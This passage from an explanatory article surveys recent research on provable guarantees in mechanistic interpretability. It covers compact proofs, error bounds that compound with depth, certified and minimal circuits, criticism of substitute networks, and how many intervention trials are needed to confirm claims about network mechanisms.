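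Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising because the method rewards both accuracy and simplicity. It would also penalize a wrong explanation of the clock or the pizza. If a proof about a pizza network assumed that the neurons receive the finished sum, it would have to treat the whole difference between that point and the midpoint as an error, which would probably leave no useful guarantee.

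### Why the errors pile up

No explanation matches a network exactly, so the proof has to allow for the parts left unexplained. Gross and colleagues describe this as setting those parts to the values that would do the most harm. In the real network, small errors usually partly cancel, as they did in the ReLU layer, but a proof can't assume this without a reason.

For example, the attention scores in their networks come from multiplying several matrices together, and the product is almost entirely one simple pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next. Approximating this product causes little error. But when the researchers approximated each matrix separately and allowed for the worst combination of errors, their upper limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation of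 why the errors don't build up.

Depth makes the problem worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a formula for how a limit on the error passes from one layer to the next:

ε_l ≤ K_l · ε_(l−1) + δ_l.

Here ε_l is the limit on the error after layer l, K_l is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a difference between two signals, and δ_l is the new error at that layer. If every layer can double a difference, an initial error of 0.01 could reach about 10 after ten layers, even with no new errors.

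The paper tries to remove another obstacle, the need to write each proof by hand. It uses a crosscoder, a separate network that reconstructs activations in many layers from one shared list of features, and shows how to turn any crosscoder into a proof about the original network. In experiments on small language models that write stories, the errors were too large for a useful guarantee about a whole model, but the researchers got useful limits within a single layer of neurons. One source of error is that several features usually affect the same neuron. On average, the strongest feature accounted for 30% of the total at each neuron. A change to the crosscoder's training raised this to 80% but increased reconstruction error by 20%.

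### Guarantees about circuits and features

Other recent methods prove narrower claims. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) look for circuits that provably stay close to the full network over a continuous range of inputs, or over a range of values for the parts outside the circuit. They also use a toy network, which again adds modulo 2, to distinguish several senses in which a circuit can be minimal.

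The toy network has inputs x₁ and x₂ and adds up six components, whose values are

x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ + x₂, x₁ + x₂ and x₂ + x₂.

Modulo 2, anything added to itself is 0, so the total is just x₂. The first component alone gives this answer. The second and fourth together also give it, because x₁ + (x₁ + x₂) = x₂. These two circuits share no components, yet each matches the network on every input, and neither has a component that could be removed. Choosing the smallest circuit would select the first component, but the network uses all six. Even a guarantee that a circuit matches the network on every input can therefore leave open how the network reached its answer.

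Another weakness is that changing a few examples can change the circuit a search finds. To address this, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, repeat the search on many random subsets of the examples and keep the components that appear consistently. They can then guarantee that adding, removing or replacing up to a certain number of examples won't change the decisions about those components. If each example has a 90% chance of being left out of a subset and the required consistency is 90%, the guarantee covers up to four changes.

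In tests on image and language models, these circuits were smaller than those from ordinary searches, and often more accurate. But a stable result can still be wrong if the search makes the same mistake every time. This kind of stability also matters less for modular addition, because researchers can use the whole addition table instead of choosing examples.

The harshest criticism comes from Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. It is aimed mainly at explanations that rely on a substitute network, like the one researchers used to trace 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ladner and Althoff tested substitute networks for five families of open models. They replaced words with synonyms or paraphrased whole sentences, then compared the 20 most active features before and after.

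Their measure of overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so the two lists of 20 have an overlap of 0.33 when they share 10 features. When one word was replaced, the average overlap across layers ranged from 0.37 to 0.79, depending on the model and the type of substitute. After a full paraphrase, it ranged from 0.13 to 0.54.

Some of this instability may come from the models themselves. Replacing a single word changed GPT-2's own next-word prediction 21% of the time, so a faithful substitute should sometimes change too. Ladner and Althoff therefore also calculated guaranteed limits on the difference between GPT-2 and its substitutes. The differences were substantial and grew in later layers. Retraining one substitute cut the limit by about 90%, but even then they could guarantee for only two or three of the 20 features that the feature would survive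 a change of wording.

The criticism is a reason to be careful with the evidence from Claude, though the study didn't test that model. The criticism matters little for the small addition networks, because researchers analyse those networks' own weights and neurons.

### What it costs to be sure

In larger models, researchers can't try every input, so they also need to know how many swaps are enough. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, derive a minimum. Let D be the information that one trial provides, on average, for distinguishing the real mechanism from the most similar mechanism that would make the claim false. An experiment that is sure to confirm a true claim, and has a probability of at most α of confirming a false one, needs an average of at least

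ln(1/α) / D

trials. If D is 0, no number of trials is enough. He and colleagues give an example of two networks, one with feedback connections and one without, whose outputs follow exactly the same probabilities at a certain delay. Comparing inputs with outputs at that delay can never distinguish them, but recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

They also trained 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to track whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. This task is repeated addition modulo 2. Each network had six hidden units, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy.

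To find out which units carry the running total, He and colleagues used interchange interventions, which replace the values of some units while the network reads a base sequence with their values from a donor sequence. Suppose the base starts with 110, the donor starts with 100, and both continue with 010. The full base sequence has three 1s, so its answer is "odd". If the swapped units carry the total, the network should continue from the donor's total and answer "even". The researchers tried every set of units on all 512 combinations of base, donor and continuation. The smallest set that succeeded more than 90% of the time had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

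So networks with the same accuracy can differ internally, but these results don't show that they use different algorithms. Two networks could use the same algorithm but spread the total over different numbers of units. The count also depends on the 90% threshold, since a set that succeeds 89.9% of the time doesn't qualify.

He and colleagues then tested claims about how many attention heads are enough for a task in seven language models with up to 7.6 billion weights. They confirmed 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 swaps for each, and 89% of the swap counts fell within the range they had predicted. One example can show that a small set of heads is enough, but showing that no smaller set is enough requires testing them all. Testing all the single heads in a model took about 1,000 swaps, and testing all the pairs took between 100,000 and 300,000.

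Testing too few inputs can easily lead researchers to accept false claims. When the researchers measured success rates on 100 prompts and accepted any set above the threshold, they accepted 38% of the claims that were false by half a percentage point. With 2,000 prompts, they still accepted 16%. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) also develops statistical methods for causal claims about networks, designed to remain valid no matter when the experimenter stops testing.

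Suppose we claim that the one-coordinate swap between sums with the same answer leaves a network's answer unchanged more than 90% of the time, and we accept a 5% risk of error. If the answer never changes, as in an ideal clock, we need at least 29 swaps by the formula. If the true rate is 91%, we need about 5,200. With p = 113, there are only about 1.44 million ways to choose a base and a donor with the same sum, so a researcher could try them all and find the exact rate.
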